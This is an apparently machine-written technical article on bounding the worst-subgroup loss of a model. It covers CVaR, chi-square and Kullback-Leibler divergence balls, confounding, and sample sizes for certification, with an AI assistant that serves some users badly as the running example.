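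The difference also shows up in models trained on real data. Duchi and colleagues trained models to predict the similarity ratings that 13 annotators gave to pairs of words. All methods did well on average, but the model trained on average loss made close to random predictions for the worst 5% or so of the test pairs. Training against the case-level tail cut the error on the worst pairs by nearly half, and training against an approximation of the conditional tail reduced it further.

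Duchi and colleagues tested both methods on a dataset about reoffending. They split the convicts in seven ways, by attributes such as race and sex, and recorded the error rate for the worse-off group in each split. Compared with average-loss training, case-level training raised this error in all seven splits, by between 1 and 11 percentage points. Conditional training lowered it in six of them, by 0.7 to 2.6 points, and raised it slightly in the split between young people and others. These reductions are small relative to error rates of around 38%.

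Reoffending is also the paper's example of a task where its assumption may fail. If the input is the type of crime and the groups differ by race, then unrecorded variables that affect who reoffends, such as income and place of residence, probably also differ between the groups. The assumption is safer when the correct answers come from human annotators who see only the input.

Suppose the tenth of users whom the assistant serves badly type the same messages as everyone else but live under different laws, so the usual answer is often wrong for them. If $Z$ is the text of the message, each message has a conditional loss of about 2%, averaged over everyone who sends it. The worst-subgroup loss is then also about 2%, and the company would wrongly conclude that no large group is badly served.

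Duchi and colleagues repair the bound by limiting how much the unrecorded variables can matter. Let $C$ stand for those variables, which statisticians call confounders. The data are at most $\delta$-confounded if, for practically every case,

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[\ell(X) \mid V] - \mathbb{E}[\ell(X) \mid V, C]\,\big| \le \delta.$$

Therefore, no subgroup of mass at least $\alpha$, even one selected partly by $C$, can have an average loss above $W_\alpha(V) + \delta$. In the example, $C$ is the user's legal system, which raises the expected loss from 2% to 11% for some users, so $\delta$ must be at least 0.09 and the corrected bound is 11%.

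Duchi and colleagues derive a training method from this definition. Setting $\delta$ to 0 trains the model against the conditional tail, and letting $\delta$ grow without limit trains it against the case-level tail. In simulations with a hidden variable, larger values of $\delta$ worked better as that variable's influence grew, and both average-loss and case-level training did worse. The weakness of this repair is that the records lack $C$, so they contain no information about $\delta$. An issuer can report how the bound changes with $\delta$, but must use knowledge of the subject to justify a particular value.

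### Restricting the rules that define a group

Instead of leaving out attributes, an issuer can keep them all and allow only certain rules for combining them. The link to the tail is an identity that Duchi and colleagues use:

$$\mathbb{E}[(\mu(Z)-\eta)_+] = \sup_{h} \mathbb{E}[h(Z)(\ell(X)-\eta)],$$

where $h$ ranges over all functions of $Z$ with values between 0 and 1. Each $h$ is a rule for membership: it gives the probability with which one keeps a case with attributes $Z$. The left-hand side is the average excess in the formula for CVaR. If one allows only some of the rules, the right-hand side can only get smaller, and the resulting figure is a lower bound on the worst-subgroup loss. Duchi and colleagues tried rules that change gradually with the inputs. They prove that the figure is still valid for any subgroup whose likelihood ratio changes gradually enough, but it guarantees nothing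 for the others.

Kearns and colleagues consider only groups defined by a family of rules over protected attributes, which they choose in advance. The family might cover all combinations of attributes, such as "black and female", or all groups that a weighted score and a cut-off can define. They then require the rate of positive labels, or of false positives, to be nearly equal across every group in the family. The same idea works for an average loss.

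The restriction removes most of the noise from the bound. The set of people whom the model happened to fail is not in the family unless some simple rule describes it. If the assistant's failures are spread evenly, every group that a rule over recorded attributes can define has a true failure rate of 2%, while the case-level figure is 20%. The sample also has to support fewer comparisons. According to Kearns and colleagues, the data needed to estimate the rates of all $2^d$ groups that $d$ attributes define grows only in proportion to $d$. For richer families, they require a bounded VC dimension, a standard measure of how many patterns a family of rules can fit.

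Finding the worst group is harder when the family of rules is restricted. If all rules are allowed, sorting by the conditional loss finds it, but in a restricted family the auditor must search. Kearns and colleagues prove that this search is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, the problem of finding a rule that predicts labels somewhat better than chance even if no rule in the family predicts them perfectly. This problem is intractable in the worst case even for simple combinations of attributes, but ordinary learning methods often solve it in practice. Using such methods, Kearns and colleagues trained classifiers on a crime dataset and roughly equalised false positive rates across every group that a weighted score over 18 protected attributes could define.

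*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) summarises later experiments by Kearns and colleagues, in which common methods for making classifiers fair often satisfied the constraint for each single attribute but substantially violated it for intersections of attributes. The problem in the race and gender example therefore also arises with common methods.

Kearns and colleagues describe a related requirement, multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed independently. It applies to models that output probabilities. In every group of the family, for example, about 30% of the people to whom the model assigns a probability of 30% must have the outcome. This makes the probabilities trustworthy within each group but does not limit the loss. If half of a group have the outcome, a model that assigns 50% to everybody in it is perfectly calibrated for that group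 but no more accurate than a coin toss.

All these methods miss groups that no rule in the family describes. If the best available rule picks out a tenth of the users, only half of whom are badly served, the search finds a failure rate of 6% and misses the 11%. A larger family may contain a better rule, but it also gives the search more chances to fit noise. Mansouri (2026), in *Fisher-Glass Learning*, addresses this problem by splitting the data. He trains a function that gives each bird photograph a membership weight, limits how far the weights can concentrate on a few photographs, then freezes the function and measures the group on photographs not used in the search. The search therefore doesn't bias the figure for the frozen group, although it may have missed a worse group.

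### The case for sorting single cases

Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026) defend the case-level tail in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, arguing that in safety-critical work large errors should be rare in the population as a whole, wherever they come from. (They call the case-level tail "marginal CVaR", whereas Duchi and colleagues use "marginal" for the conditional version.) They mainly criticize a measure that takes the tail of possible losses for each instance, such as a patient, and then averages these tails over all instances. In such an average, small errors for most patients can offset large errors for a few. The case-level tail prevents this, because a large enough mass of high losses enters the tail whether it falls on many patients or on one who is systematically mishandled.

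This objection does not apply to $W_\alpha(Z)$, which averages only over the worst-off units and which Löhr and colleagues mention separately as a measure used in work on fairness. But $W_\alpha(Z)$ still lets good cases offset bad ones within the same unit. Suppose one user in ten gets a dangerous answer in a tenth of their conversations, and that a dangerous answer has a loss of 100 and every other answer a loss of 0. Dangerous answers then make up 1% of all conversations, so the worst 1% of conversations have an average loss of 100. The worst 1% of users have an average loss of only 10, because each has nine harmless conversations for every dangerous one. The measure that Löhr and colleagues reject also gives 10, since a tenth of users have a tail loss of 100 and the rest have a tail loss of 0.

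If one dangerous answer can kill somebody, nine harmless ones don't make up for it, and the figure of 100 describes the danger better. This argument requires losses that record how severe a failure is. With pass-or-fail losses, the case-level tail gives no information beyond the average failure rate.

A company doesn't need to choose $Z$ if the case-level tail is already acceptable at the company's minimum mass, because that bound needs no assumption about confounders. Otherwise, it has to justify a narrower $Z$ by explaining why the groups it cares about differ in those attributes and in nothing else that affects the loss.

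## Choosing the minimum mass, the divergence and the radius

After deciding what to average, the issuer has to choose $\alpha$, the size of the smallest group the guarantee should cover. We can calculate the drawbacks of each choice, but someone still has to decide which groups are worth covering despite them.

### Where α comes from

A company that promises to serve every group that makes up a tenth of its users acceptably can set $\alpha$ to 0.1 if its reference distribution gives all users equal weight. If the distribution counts conversations instead, $\alpha$ has to be smaller to cover a group of that size whose members converse less than average. In the earlier example of users who have partly given up on the assistant, it has to be 0.036 or less.

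A practitioner can also set the minimum mass $\alpha$ to the share of a known group. If a language survey shows that speakers of a certain dialect send 6% of the messages, then with $\alpha = 0.06$ the guarantee covers them and every unknown group at least as large. Hashimoto and colleagues need only a lower bound on the smallest group's share, and Zhai and colleagues note in *DORO* that their training method needs no information about the groups beyond this share. For $K$ groups, *Contextures* (Zhai, 2025) caps the likelihood ratio at $K$. This amounts to $\alpha = 1/K$, which covers every group only if they are all equally large.

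Guessing too high weakens the guarantee without destroying it. Take a group $G$ of mass $a$ below $\alpha$, and add other cases until its mass is $\alpha$. The enlarged group obeys the bound, and if losses are never negative, its average is at least $a/\alpha$ times that of $G$. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell \mid G] \le \frac{\alpha}{a}\, W_\alpha.$$

A group half as large as the issuer assumed can have at most twice the promised loss. By the same argument, halving $\alpha$ can at most double the bound. Here is what a smaller $\alpha$ costs for the assistant that fails in 2% of its conversations, with a tenth of its users seeing failures in 11% and the rest in 1%:

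| Minimum mass α | Bound from single conversations | Bound from users' failure rates |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4% | 3% |
| 20% | 10% | 6% |
| 10% | 20% | 11% |
| 5% | 40% | 11% |
| 2% | 100% | 11% |

The bound from users' rates levels off at 11%, but a smaller $\alpha$ still makes the bound harder to estimate because fewer sampled users fall in the tail. An issuer who cannot justify any single $\alpha$ could publish the whole column.

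A good choice of $\alpha$ may not stay good, because badly served people leave. Hashimoto and colleagues give a condition under which a group's share stays above $\alpha$ from one round of training to the next. Suppose that $\alpha$ is 0.1, that no group keeps more than 90% of its users per round, and that the group in question supplies 12% of new users. If its share is above 10% now and the total number of users is no more than ten times the number of new arrivals per round, it is enough for the group to keep 88% of its members:

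$$1 - (1-0.9)\times\frac{0.12}{0.1} = 0.88.$$

To turn this into a limit on the group's loss, the company would need to know how retention depends on loss, and the paper says its condition is hard to verify in practice. It is easier to measure how many users leave overall and set $\alpha$ with some margin.

### Divergences that charge by degree

With $\alpha = 0.1$, the cap on the likelihood ratio permits a ratio of 9.9 at no charge and forbids 10.1 outright. A divergence ball built from a smooth convex function $f$ instead charges more for larger ratios and limits the average charge. Duchi and Namkoong work mostly with the Cressie-Read family, in which a number $k$ controls how steeply the charge rises:

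$$f_k(t) = \frac{t^k - kt + k - 1}{k(k-1)}.$$

When $k=2$, $f_k(t)$ is $(t-1)^2/2$, half the chi-square function. As $k$ approaches 1, it becomes $t\log t - t + 1$, which gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Some papers include the factor of 1/2 in the chi-square divergence and others don't, which causes problems below. Here $r$ is a radius for $\int (L-1)^2\,dP$, without the 1/2, and $\rho$ is a radius for the divergence defined by $f_k$, so $r = 2\rho$ when $k=2$.

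Since $L$ averages 1, the divergence depends only on the average of $L^k$:

$$\mathbb{E}_P[f_k(L)] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_P[L^k] - 1}{k(k-1)}.$$

A group with sharp boundaries and mass 0.1 has a ratio of 10 on its own cases and 0 elsewhere. Its divergence is about 2.3 for Kullback-Leibler, 2.9 for $k=1.5$, 4.5 for $k=2$ and 83 for $k=4$. A steeper $f$ thus makes concentration on a small group much more expensive, and a ball of given radius has room only for larger groups. Solving for the mass gives the smallest group of this kind that fits into the ball:

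$$a = \big(1 + k(k-1)\rho\big)^{-1/(k-1)}.$$

With $\rho = 3$, the ball includes groups as small as 5% for Kullback-Leibler, 9% for $k=1.5$, 14% for $k=2$ and 30% for $k=4$. Since $f_k(0) = 1/k$, the penalty for leaving a case out altogether falls as $k$ grows. Balls of the same radius $\rho$ are therefore not strictly nested, and Duchi and Namkoong's summary that the ball shrinks as $k$ grows is right only for large ratios.

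### The worst case as a minimisation

The highest expected loss over a ball looks hard to compute, because the ball contains infinitely many distributions. As with CVaR, one can replace the search with a minimisation over a few numbers. Take any $Q$ in the ball, any number $\eta$ and any $\lambda > 0$. Because $L$ averages 1 and $\rho - \mathbb{E}_P[f(L)]$ is not negative,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] = \eta + \mathbb{E}_P[L(\ell-\eta)] \le \eta + \lambda\rho + \mathbb{E}_P\big[L(\ell-\eta) - \lambda f(L)\big].$$

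Here $\lambda$ acts as a price per unit of divergence. For each case separately, replace $L$ with whatever number $t$ makes the last bracket largest. The result involves the convex conjugate of $f$, which is $f^*(s) = \sup_{t \ge 0}\{st - f(t)\}$, and no longer involves $Q$. Minimising over $\lambda$ and $\eta$ gives the best bound of this kind:

$$\sup_{Q}\,\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] = \inf_{\lambda \ge 0,\,\eta} \left\{ \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_P\!\left[f^*\!\left(\frac{\ell-\eta}{\lambda}\right)\right] + \lambda\rho + \eta \right\}.$$

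The steps above prove only that the left side is at most the right. Duchi and Namkoong take the equality from Shapiro and from Ben-Tal and colleagues.

For the Cressie-Read family, one can work out the best $\lambda$ by hand. With $k=2$, the conjugate is $f_2^*(s) = \frac12\big[(s+1)_+^2 - 1\big]$. Substituting it and writing $\eta'$ for $\eta - \lambda$ turns the expression in braces into

$$\frac{1}{2\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\ell-\eta')_+^2\big] + \lambda\Big(\rho + \frac12\Big) + \eta'.$$

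The first term falls as $\lambda$ grows and the second rises. Their sum is smallest at $\lambda = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P[(\ell-\eta')_+^2]/(1+2\rho)}$, which leaves

$$\sqrt{1+2\rho}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P[(\ell-\eta')_+^2]} + \eta'.$$

The same calculation for any $k > 1$ is Lemma 1 of Duchi and Namkoong:

$$\sup_Q \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] = \inf_\eta \left\{ c_k(\rho)\, \mathbb{E}_P\big[(\ell-\eta)_+^{k_*}\big]^{1/k_*} + \eta \right\}, \qquad c_k(\rho) = \big(1+k(k-1)\rho\big)^{1/k},$$

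where $k_* = k/(k-1)$. This closely resembles the formula for CVaR. Only losses above a threshold count, but raising the excess to the power $k_*$ gives the largest losses extra influence. As $k$ goes to infinity, $k_*$ goes to 1 and the extra influence disappears.

The power also determines which losses a ball can handle. The bound is finite only if the average of $\ell^{k_*}$ is finite: the second moment for chi-square, the third for $k = 1.5$, and just the mean for CVaR. The paper shows that any $f$ that grows like $t^k$ makes the same demand. Kullback-Leibler needs more than any fixed power. Its formula reduces to

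$$\inf_{\lambda > 0} \big\{ \lambda \log \mathbb{E}_P[e^{\ell/\lambda}] + \lambda\rho \big\},$$

so the average of $e^{\ell/\lambda}$ has to be finite for some $\lambda$.

This matters if the loss is, say, the money that a wrong answer costs somebody, but not if it is a failure rate or a score from 0 to 10. Suppose the probability of a cost above $x$ falls in proportion to $x^{-1.8}$. The mean is then finite and the variance infinite, so CVaR is finite, but the bounds from the chi-square and Kullback-Leibler balls are infinite at every positive radius.

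### From a mass to a radius

To use a ball for a subgroup guarantee, the issuer needs a radius large enough to contain every subgroup of mass at least $\alpha$. The smallest such radius follows from convexity. Between 0 and $1/\alpha$, the function $f$ lies on or below the straight line that joins its two end values:

$$f(t) \le (1-\alpha t)\,f(0) + \alpha t\, f(1/\alpha).$$

Put $t = L$ and average over the reference distribution. Since $\alpha L$ averages $\alpha$,

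$$\mathbb{E}_P[f(L)] \le (1-\alpha)\,f(0) + \alpha\, f(1/\alpha).$$

This is an equality for a group of mass exactly $\alpha$ with sharp boundaries, because its ratio is either 0 or $1/\alpha$. If such a group exists, no smaller radius is large enough.

For chi-square, $f(0) = 1$ and $f(1/\alpha) = (1/\alpha - 1)^2$, and the right-hand side simplifies to

$$r = (1-\alpha) + \frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{\alpha} = \frac{1}{\alpha} - 1.$$

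For Kullback-Leibler, it simplifies to $\log(1/\alpha)$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the radii are 9 and about 2.3.

These radii make the formula for the worst case much tidier. For every $k$ in the family, the constant $c_k$ becomes $\alpha^{-1/k_*}$, and the bound is

$$\inf_\eta \left\{ \left(\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\ell-\eta)_+^{k_*}\big]\right)^{1/k_*} + \eta \right\}.$$

Setting $k_* = 1$ gives CVaR. Once the radii match in this way, each ball is a Rényi ball of radius $\log(1/\alpha)$, so the balls are nested. A lower $k$ gives a larger ball and a bound at least as high.

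### The price of the extra distributions

How much higher can be seen from the assistant's passes and failures, with $p = 0.02$ and $\alpha = 0.1$. For chi-square, subtract the average loss and apply the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] = p + \mathbb{E}_P[(\ell-p)(L-1)] \le p + \sqrt{r\,p(1-p)}.$$

At $r = 9$ this is $0.02 + \sqrt{9 \times 0.0196} = 0.02 + 0.42 = 44\%$. The ball contains a distribution with that failure rate, which makes each failure 22 times as probable as before and each success $4/7$ times as probable. Restricting to a subgroup of mass 10% can make an outcome at most 10 times as probable, so the ball includes a shift towards a much smaller group.

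For Kullback-Leibler, the highest failure rate $q$ in the ball solves

$$q\log\frac{q}{0.02} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{0.98} = \log 10,$$

and the solution is about 73.5%. Failures become nearly 37 times as probable.

Hashimoto and colleagues use a chi-square ball with the larger radius $(1/\alpha - 1)^2$, which is 81 here. The Cauchy-Schwarz formula then gives 128%, which no distribution can reach. The true maximum is 100%, because the ball contains the distribution made up entirely of failures, whose divergence is $1/0.02 - 1 = 49$.

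| Set of distributions | Radius | Highest failure rate | Largest likelihood ratio in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroups of at least 10% (CVaR) | cap of 10 | 20% | 10 |
| Chi-square | 9 | 44% | 22 |
| Kullback-Leibler | log 10 | 73.5% | 37 |
| Chi-square, as in Hashimoto and colleagues | 81 | 100% | 50 |

All four figures are valid bounds for every subgroup of at least a tenth, but only CVaR gives the tightest possible bound. The other three are looser because they also protect against cases the company did not ask about.

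The first three sets in the table are nested, so for any loss CVaR is at most the chi-square bound at radius 9, which is at most the Kullback-Leibler bound. The chi-square ball of radius 81 does not contain the Kullback-Leibler ball, and its bound can be lower. At a failure rate of 0.1%, for example, it is about 29%, against 43% for Kullback-Leibler. If the loss is each user's failure rate, however, all four bounds are 11%. The variance is then 0.0009, so the chi-square bound at radius 9 is $0.02 + 3 \times 0.03 = 11\%$, and the two larger balls cannot exceed this because no user has a higher rate. Hashimoto and colleagues likewise expect their bound to be tight when everyone in a group has the same loss. In this example, averaging each user's losses to remove chance variation therefore matters far more than the choice of ball.

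### Checking the larger radius

The radius of 81 comes from replacing $(L-1)^2$ on every case with its largest possible value. But $L$ can equal $1/\alpha$ on at most a share $\alpha$ of the cases, so the average of $(L-1)^2$ is far smaller. A chi-square ball of radius $r$ contains every subgroup of mass at least $1/(1+r)$. At $r = 81$ that minimum is $1/82$, or about 1.2%, so a company that wanted to protect subgroups down to 10% of the cases gets a looser bound that covers subgroups down to 1.2%.

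The proof also has a gap for groups that make up more than half of the data. Where such a group has no cases, $L$ is 0 and $(L-1)^2$ is 1, which exceeds $(1/\alpha-1)^2$ when $\alpha$ is above one half. The proposition itself then fails. Suppose a group makes up 80% of the data and the model fails on everyone in it and nobody else. The formula gives a radius of $(1/0.8 - 1)^2 = 0.0625$, and the highest failure rate in that ball is $0.8 + \sqrt{0.0625 \times 0.16} = 90\%$, below the group's 100%. The gap does not affect how Hashimoto and colleagues use the result. They base the radius on the smallest group, which makes up at most half of the data if the groups partition it, so the ball is large enough for a majority group too.

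A second slip concerns the constant in front of the square root. Hashimoto and colleagues define the chi-square divergence without the half, but give the constant as

$$C = \sqrt{2\Big(\frac{1}{\alpha}-1\Big)^2 + 1}.$$

The factor of 2 applies to the definition with the half. Zhai and colleagues, who keep the half and use the same ball, get $\sqrt{1 + (1/\alpha-1)^2}$. For $\alpha = 0.1$, the first constant is about 12.8 and the second about 9.1, while the smallest sufficient radius needs only $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$, about 3.2. The mistake is conservative, because it is equivalent to using a radius of 162. If $\eta$ is tuned, as the paper suggests, the mistake doesn't affect training, because $C$ then has no effect on which model is best. Anyone who publishes the resulting number as a guarantee should use the smaller constant.

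### Reasons to use a smooth ball anyway

If CVaR is the tightest bound for subgroups of mass $\alpha$, it may seem odd that anybody uses another ball. The main reason is that CVaR has a hard cutoff. Return to the ten kinds of request with losses 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and take $\alpha = 0.3$. The worst-case weights on the four highest losses are:

| Loss | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
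| Weight under CVaR | 0 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Weight under chi-square (r = 7/3) | 0.56 | 1.85 | 3.15 | 4.44 |

Neither method gives any weight to losses below 3. CVaR is 7 and the chi-square bound is 7.29. If an update to the model brings the losses of 3 and 5 together at about 4, a tiny further change can move CVaR's entire weight of 3.33 from one kind of request to the other. The chi-square weights change gradually because they are proportional to the excess over the threshold, here about 2.13. Duchi and Namkoong point out that the worst-case weights on a sample are unique for chi-square balls unless all losses are equal. When the weights are unique, the bound has a well-defined gradient, equal to the weighted average of the gradients for single cases. Under CVaR, ties at the threshold can leave several sets of worst-case weights. Hashimoto and colleagues give ease of optimization as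 one reason for choosing chi-square, and report that it did better in their experiments than other $f$-divergence balls.

The hard cutoff also hides differences within the tail. The assistant with a failure rate of 11% for a tenth of its users and 1% for the rest has a user-level CVaR of 11% at $\alpha = 0.1$. So does an assistant with a failure rate of 21% for a twentieth of its users and 1% for the rest. Both fail in 2% of conversations overall, but the chi-square bound at radius 9 is 11% for the first and 15% for the second. A company that picked 10% only because it had no better number might well want to know that the second assistant treats a smaller group much worse.

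### Choosing a ball without a known group size

Often nobody can justify a particular $\alpha$ from which to compute a radius. *Contextures* says that the radius comes from prior knowledge about the shifted distribution, but this gives little help when that knowledge is missing. Duchi and Namkoong call how to choose $f$ and the radius an important open question, and offer two heuristics that use variation within the available data as a proxy for future shifts.

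One method sorts the training cases by their correct answers and cuts them into five groups of equal size. The engineer holds back a fifth of each group, trains models on the rest with various values of $k$ and $\rho$, and scores each model by its loss on the worst of the five held-back sets. In a simulation with 1,000 training cases and a hidden minority of 10%, the settings chosen this way improved results for the minority and made the average only very slightly worse. The method needs no extra data, but it relies on the model's loss varying with the correct answer. If the hidden minority has much the same mix of correct answers as everyone else, the loss may be similar across all five groups.

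The other heuristic needs a small extra dataset from some group that the model serves worse than average. The engineer picks the $k$ and $\rho$ whose model has the lowest loss on that dataset, hoping that the model will also do well for other groups of similar size. Duchi and Namkoong tested this in a simulation where a hidden variable between 0 and 1 changed the relation between inputs and answers, and low values were rare. They tuned on 100 extra cases with the variable at 0.5 and tested at 0, the rarest extreme. The chosen model did well there and gave up little average performance, while sorting by correct answers gave a somewhat conservative choice. These were linear models with two inputs, so the result is encouraging but not strong evidence about large systems.

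Neither heuristic guarantees anything about the groups it imitates. According to the paper, the only formal guarantee is for shifts inside the resulting ball, but we can calculate which subgroups that ball covers. For example, the largest chi-square radius in the paper's digit-recognition experiment was $\rho = 50$, or $r = 100$, which covers every subgroup with mass at least $1/101$, just under 1%.

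The bound at a given radius does not describe a fixed group size, which is why Duchi and Namkoong warn that connecting radius and subgroup size precisely is challenging. At radius 9, the 44% computed from passes and failures is the failure rate of the worst 4.5% of conversations, while the 11% computed from users' rates describes the worst tenth of users. The losses determine the worst distribution, so the effective group size can change whenever the model does. An issuer can therefore train against whichever ball works best, but should base a published promise about groups of a given size on the CVaR of the finished model at an $\alpha$ fixed beforehand.

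## Estimating the bound and certifying a finished model

The obvious estimate of the worst-subgroup loss, the average of the worst share $\alpha$ of the sampled losses, tends to be too low. Suppose that the assistant fails in 2% of its conversations and that $\alpha$ is also 2%, so the true CVaR of single conversations is 100%. A sample of 1,000 conversations contains about 20 failures. If it contains 25, the estimate is still 100%, but if it contains 15, the estimate falls to 75%. Over many samples the estimate averages about 91%. An issuer who publishes it without a margin will usually promise a lower loss than the model's true one.

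### How many cases a tail needs

We can derive a margin for single cases from the minimisation formula. Assume that the $n$ sampled cases are independent draws from the reference distribution and that losses lie between 0 and $M$. Fix a threshold $\eta \ge 0$ before looking at the sample, perhaps using older data, and let $Y = (\ell - \eta)_+$ be the excess over it. Every threshold gives a valid bound, so

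$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\ell) \le \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\mathbb{E}_P[Y],$$

and the issuer only needs an upper limit on $\mathbb{E}_P[Y]$. The average of non-negative quantities rarely falls far below its expectation. Using $e^{-u} \le 1 - u + u^2/2$ for $u \ge 0$, one can show that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathbb{E}_P[Y] \le \bar{Y} + \sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathbb{E}_P[Y^2]\log(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

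where $\bar Y$ is the sample average. If at most a share $\alpha$ of all cases have losses above $\eta$, then $\mathbb{E}_P[Y^2]$ is at most $\alpha M^2$, and

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\ell) \le \eta + \frac{\bar Y}{\alpha} + M\sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/\delta)}{\alpha n}}.$$

A threshold that is slightly too low does little harm. If a share $2\alpha$ of the cases lies above it, the margin grows by a factor of only $\sqrt 2$.

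The margin depends on $\alpha$ and $n$ only through $\alpha n$, the number of sampled cases one expects in the tail. At 95% confidence, a margin of 5% of the maximum loss takes about 2,400 of them:

| Minimum mass α | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 24,000 |
| 1% | 240,000 |
| 0.1% | 2.4 million |

Making $\alpha$ 100 times smaller requires 100 times as much data for the same margin, and in general no method can avoid this. If losses are 0 or $M$ and the failure rate is near $\alpha$, no method can reliably distinguish two failure rates that differ by much less than $\sqrt{\alpha/n}$ from $n$ cases. CVaR divides the failure rate by $\alpha$, so this uncertainty becomes $1/\sqrt{\alpha n}$.

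Duchi and Namkoong prove a lower bound of this kind for Cressie-Read balls. If the radius matches $\alpha$ and the power $k$ grows without limit, the ball becomes the cap on the likelihood ratio, and their result becomes

$$\frac{M}{8}\sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha}{8\alpha n}}.$$

For all but tiny samples, every estimator has at least this expected error on some distribution of losses. The constant is nearly sixty times smaller than the one in the 95% margin, so a better method could need much less data. It would still need 100 times as much data if $\alpha$ were 100 times smaller.

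### Wider balls and unbounded losses

Estimating the bound for smooth balls can take much more data. For losses between 0 and $M$, Duchi and Namkoong show that the error of the sample estimate shrinks like $n^{-1/\max(k_*,2)}$, up to a logarithmic factor, where $k_* = k/(k-1)$. They prove that no estimator can improve on this rate for all such losses. At this rate, halving the error takes four times the data for chi-square ($k=2$), eight times for $k=1.5$, and 32 times for $k=1.25$.

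A wide ball gives great weight to events that a sample may miss. If a model fails on average once in 10,000 cases, a sample of 10,000 has a 37% chance of containing no failures. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and matching radii, these rare failures add 0.1 percentage points to CVaR, 3 points to the chi-square bound and 8 points to the bound for $k=1.5$. An issuer whose sample missed them would understate each bound by that amount.

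If the loss has no maximum, a single case can matter even more. Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, assume only that the average of $\ell^{1+\lambda}$ is at most some number $V$, for a $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Their error term for a fixed model is

$$\frac{2}{\alpha}\,V^{1/(1+\lambda)}\left(\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{n}\right)^{\lambda/(1+\lambda)}.$$

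As printed, the theorem limits how far the sample's CVaR can exceed the true CVaR, but this limit cannot hold for the plain sample average. One counterexample has $\lambda = 0.5$, $V = 1$, $\alpha = 0.1$, 10,000 cases, and a loss that is 3,028 with probability six in a million and 0 otherwise. The true CVaR is 0.18, and at 95% confidence the theorem allows an excess of only 1.43. But about 5.8% of samples contain at least one of the large losses, and their CVaR is 3.03 or more, an excess of more than 2.8.

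A certificate needs a bound in the opposite direction, and the term is correct for that bound. If we replace $u^2/2$ with $u^{1+\lambda}$ in the exponential inequality above, the fixed-threshold argument gives the same expression with $\log(1/\delta)$ in place of $\log(2/\delta)$.

Because of the factor of $1/\alpha$, small groups require far more data. When $\lambda = 1$, which corresponds to a finite variance, making $\alpha$ 100 times smaller requires 10,000 times as much data for the same margin. When $\lambda = 0.5$, it requires a million times as much. Mulumudi and colleagues prove that the dependence on $\alpha$ and $n$ is unavoidable in the related problem of training a model. The issuer must also know $V$ and can't confirm it from a sample, because the losses that would refute it may be too rare to appear. Capping the loss, where that makes sense, avoids both problems.

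The cases may also be dependent, since one user's conversations resemble one another and a system failure can affect a whole afternoon's traffic. Mulumudi and colleagues also analyze data whose dependence decays exponentially over time, and find that $n$ cases are then equivalent to about $n/\log n$ independent ones. Their result doesn't apply if the same user's conversations stay similar indefinitely. Sampling users independently and drawing one conversation from each is safer in that case.

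### Bounding the whole distribution at once

*Quantile Risk Control* (2022) uses a different method to bound CVaR. It sets a lower limit on the share of cases with losses below each value by inverting a statistical test of whether a sample could have come from a given distribution. The limit holds for all values at once with the chosen confidence. Computing CVaR as if losses were as high as this limit permits gives an upper bound that needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution.

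The simplest test of this kind is the one-sided Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. It allows the observed share to exceed the true share by at most

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

which is 1.2 percentage points for 10,000 cases at 95% confidence. To get the bound, one moves the best 1.2% of the sampled cases to the maximum loss and averages the worst share $\alpha$ of the result. If the assistant fails in 2% of the sample, the bound at $\alpha = 0.1$ is $(0.012 + 0.02)/0.1$, or about 32%. The bound with a fixed threshold is about 28%. At $\alpha = 0.01$ the moved cases fill the entire tail, so the Kolmogorov-Smirnov bound is the maximum loss whatever the model does.

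*Quantile Risk Control* uses more refined tests, but *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (2026) says bounds from one-sided tests still often overestimate risk. It describes a later approach that gives tighter bounds by computing the risk from the sample and adding a correction.

The older approach has one advantage for an issuer. A single limit on the distribution covers every $\alpha$ at once, so the issuer can publish bounds for many group sizes, or choose $\alpha$ after seeing the results, and still be 95% confident that all the bounds hold. The margin with a fixed threshold holds for only one $\alpha$, and not if the issuer picked that $\alpha$ because it gave the best-looking result.

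### Why sorting users by their records fails

All these methods require observations of the quantity whose tail they bound. If the company wants to bound the tail over users, that quantity is each user's long-run failure rate, and a few conversations per user aren't enough to measure it.

Suppose every user truly has a failure rate of 2% and the company has ten conversations with each. The number of failures $K$ in a user's record then follows a binomial distribution, with a mean of 0.2. The probability of at least one failure is

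$$P(K \ge 1) = 1 - 0.98^{10} = 0.183,$$

and the probability of two or more is only 0.016. The worst tenth of users therefore consists of everyone with at least two failures and some of those with one, which makes the threshold one failure. The average excess over it is

$$\mathbb{E}[(K-1)_+] = \mathbb{E}[K] - P(K \ge 1) = 0.2 - 0.183 = 0.017.$$

The CVaR formula gives $1 + 0.017/0.1 = 1.17$ failures in ten conversations, so the worst tenth of users appear to have a failure rate of 11.7%, although they are no worse off than anyone else.

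This is higher than the true figure of 11% in the scenario where the assistant really does serve a tenth of its users badly. Sorting records in that scenario gives 14.5%. More users don't help, because each new user brings another record of only ten conversations. The illusion fades only with longer records:

| Conversations per user | Apparent failure rate of the worst tenth, when every user's true rate is 2% |
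|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 10 | 11.7% |
| 100 | 4.7% |
| 1,000 | about 2.8% |

With enough users, these figures are valid upper bounds because chance variation can only raise the average of a tail, but they are very loose.

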